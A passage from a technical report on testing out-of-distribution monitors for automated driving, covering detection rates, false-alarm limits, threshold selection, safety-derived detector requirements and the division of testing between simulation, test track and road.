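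Requiring confirmation over several frames also lowers d. Suppose the monitor flags each frame of a hazardous error with a probability of 90%, independently, and the car has five frames in which to raise an alarm before it is too late to stop. The monitor catches almost every error if one flagged frame is enough to raise the alarm, but only 87% if it needs three in a row, well below the 99% the example requires. In one simulated drive in *AutoAgent0* (2026), which tested a system for supervising driving software, an uncertainty warning did not last for the three consecutive updates required, and the car hit a pedestrian.

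*RESCUE* gives a formula for the false-alarm rate above which a monitor wastes more than it saves. An alarm on a failing attempt saves the remaining steps, while a false alarm wastes a good attempt and requires a restart. In the two main conditions, the limit was only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts, even for a detector that recognised every failure immediately. One real monitor found 88% of failures, on average at step 133 of 220. Its limit was 1.0%, but its actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%. The gains and losses from alarms in a car are different and much harder to put into one unit, but the same reasoning applies, and the limit is lower when failures are rarer or alarms come later.

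### Choosing a threshold before the threat is known

Engineers have to fix the monitor's threshold before they know which unusual inputs the car will meet. They can set a false-alarm rate with ordinary data alone, but *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out that they would also need unusual data to choose the best trade-off between false alarms and missed detections. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, also warn that a threshold based on ordinary data doesn't control how often the monitor misses unusual inputs. They propose updating the threshold during operation with human feedback. To test such a monitor, engineers would have to fix the updating rule in advance and include the feedback in the experiment.

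A monitor's false-alarm rate may differ from its target. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) set detectors to a 10% false-alarm rate on training data and measured 19.4% on new ordinary data. In *RESCUE*, two monitors with a 5% target had rates of 7.25% and 26.5%. The random version therefore has to match the interventions that actually occur in the test.

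In the 2024 study by Dang and colleagues, examples of unrelated threats were no substitute for examples of the actual one. One likely reason is that a varied collection of threats spreads the scores so widely that no single threshold suits them. Without knowledge of the threat, Dang and colleagues recommend using ordinary images and choosing the threshold with the highest g-mean:

g-mean = √(share of wrong outputs rejected × share of correct outputs accepted)

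A monitor that rejects everything scores zero, so this measure avoids the useless thresholds that the researchers' first method often chose. It also gave a better balance than the common practice of accepting 95% of correct outputs.

But g-mean gives missed errors and false alarms equal weight, which suits few safety requirements. A threshold that rejects 75% of wrong outputs and accepts 75% of correct ones has a g-mean of 0.75. One that rejects 99% of wrong outputs and accepts 50% of correct ones has a g-mean of 0.70. If the requirement is 99% detection, engineers should start with the thresholds that achieve it and then check whether the car can operate with the resulting false alarms. If it can't, they need a better monitor, a better network or a narrower ODD.

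In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) create test threats from the training data. They leave out some classes, retrain the network on the rest, and tune the detector to recognise the missing classes. After repeating this with different classes, they apply the tuned detector to the original network. For one detector with seven settings, the AUROC on handwritten digits was 0.79 with this method and 0.52 after tuning on random noise. The gains were smaller and less consistent for simpler detectors. The method requires training many copies of the network. The missing classes also come from the same collection of images as the rest, so they may not resemble a threat from outside it.

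A monitor can do well on one threat and fail completely on another. In *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024), one monitor had the highest AUROC of all on noisy digits, at 0.89, but scored about zero when the researchers inverted the colours. The paper's software lets engineers state an objective, such as catching as many blurred images as possible while accepting at least 70% of ordinary ones. Such an objective is easier to connect to a safety requirement than an average over many test sets. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) adds detection delay as a criterion, because the detector with the best ranking may not have the fewest false alarms or the quickest response.

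### From a safety goal to a requirement on the detector

A threshold can only be right or wrong in relation to a requirement. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, proposed deriving one from a safety goal. They begin with a limit on the network's error rate within its ODD and arrive at four requirements:

1. The OOD detector accepts only inputs inside the ODD.
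2. If the system is uncertain and reports this, the report counts as a correct output.
3. When the system is certain, its error rate stays below the limit.
4. The OOD detector flags every input on which the network is uncertain.

The first and fourth apply to the detector itself, and engineers can test them separately. Testing the first requires inputs from outside the ODD. Cheng and colleagues suggest collecting these for a year from cars that use the same sensors for driver assistance, since their owners drive in all kinds of conditions. The manufacturer could later upgrade the cars to automated driving within a narrower ODD.

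For the fourth, the researchers suggest making many slightly altered copies of an image and checking how the network handles them, rather than relying on the network's own confidence, which can be misplaced. They also recommend describing the ODD by features that a detector could recognise, such as weather or the appearance of pedestrians. If the ODD is the city of Munich, an ordinary OOD detector is unlikely to distinguish its streets from those of other German cities.

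These four requirements are clearly better than asking for "a robust detector", but they do not yet describe a safe car. Under the second requirement, every report of uncertainty is a success whatever the car does next, which in effect sets q to zero. The four requirements also set no limit on false alarms, so a detector that rejects everything would satisfy the first and fourth. For the worked example, a fuller requirement would be that the monitor and fallback together handle at least 99% of hazardous errors, with a stated maximum number of needless interventions per hour. The engineers would also have to allow for the harm those interventions cause.

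### Simulation, test track and road

No single setting can supply all the values. The table suggests a division of the work.

| Quantity | Best source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (d) | Simulation, with rare scenes and sensor faults added | Real images may cause different errors |
| Fallback failures (q) | Simulation for traffic, test track for braking and delays | Simulated drivers may react unrealistically, and tracks allow few encounters |
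| Hazardous errors per hour (h) | Road recordings, with people labelling a sample | Rare errors require very large samples |
| Needless interventions per hour (g) | Shadow mode on the road | The car does not actually brake |
| Harm per needless intervention (c) | Simulation and test track | Depends on how closely others follow |

Engineers should compare the three versions mainly in simulation, where they can repeat a dangerous scene exactly. They would then repeat a sample of the scenes on a test track, with a remotely controlled car following behind. If the alarms came later or the brakes responded more slowly than in simulation, they would correct d and q.

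Road data could not supply the whole comparison. Hodge and colleagues note that examples of situations that lead to serious accidents can be expensive and dangerous to collect. Switching off a monitor that engineers believe to be protective would also expose the public to a known risk. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) cites an estimate that validating a highway driving function may take more than 6.62 billion kilometres of testing. Road data does, however, provide the true mix of conditions, which simulators cannot.

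### Unknowns that remain after any test

A sample of 299 hazardous errors can leave out a whole category. If one kind of error makes up 1% of the total, the chance that it never appears in the sample is about 5%. If the monitor misses every error of that kind, those errors alone bring its miss rate to the 0.01 limit. A larger sample makes this less likely, but it can still leave out a rarer category. The problem is worse in simulation, because a hazard that nobody programmed cannot appear.

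More unlabelled data would not necessarily help. Balachandran proved that a harmless change in ordinary inputs can produce exactly the same stream as the arrival of dangerous inputs that look just like the strangest ordinary ones. For example, if 5% of inputs are dangerous and indistinguishable from the strangest 10% of ordinary inputs, the two groups together make up 14.5% of the stream. A detector that must not flag more than 10% of inputs in the harmless case can then catch at most 69% of the dangerous ones, however long it runs.

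Balachandran also cites a 2022 proof that out-of-distribution detection cannot be learned without some restriction on what the unusual inputs may be. Every test therefore relies on an assumption about future inputs. Engineers can label recordings to find out which of the two situations a car has encountered, but only for changes that have already happened.
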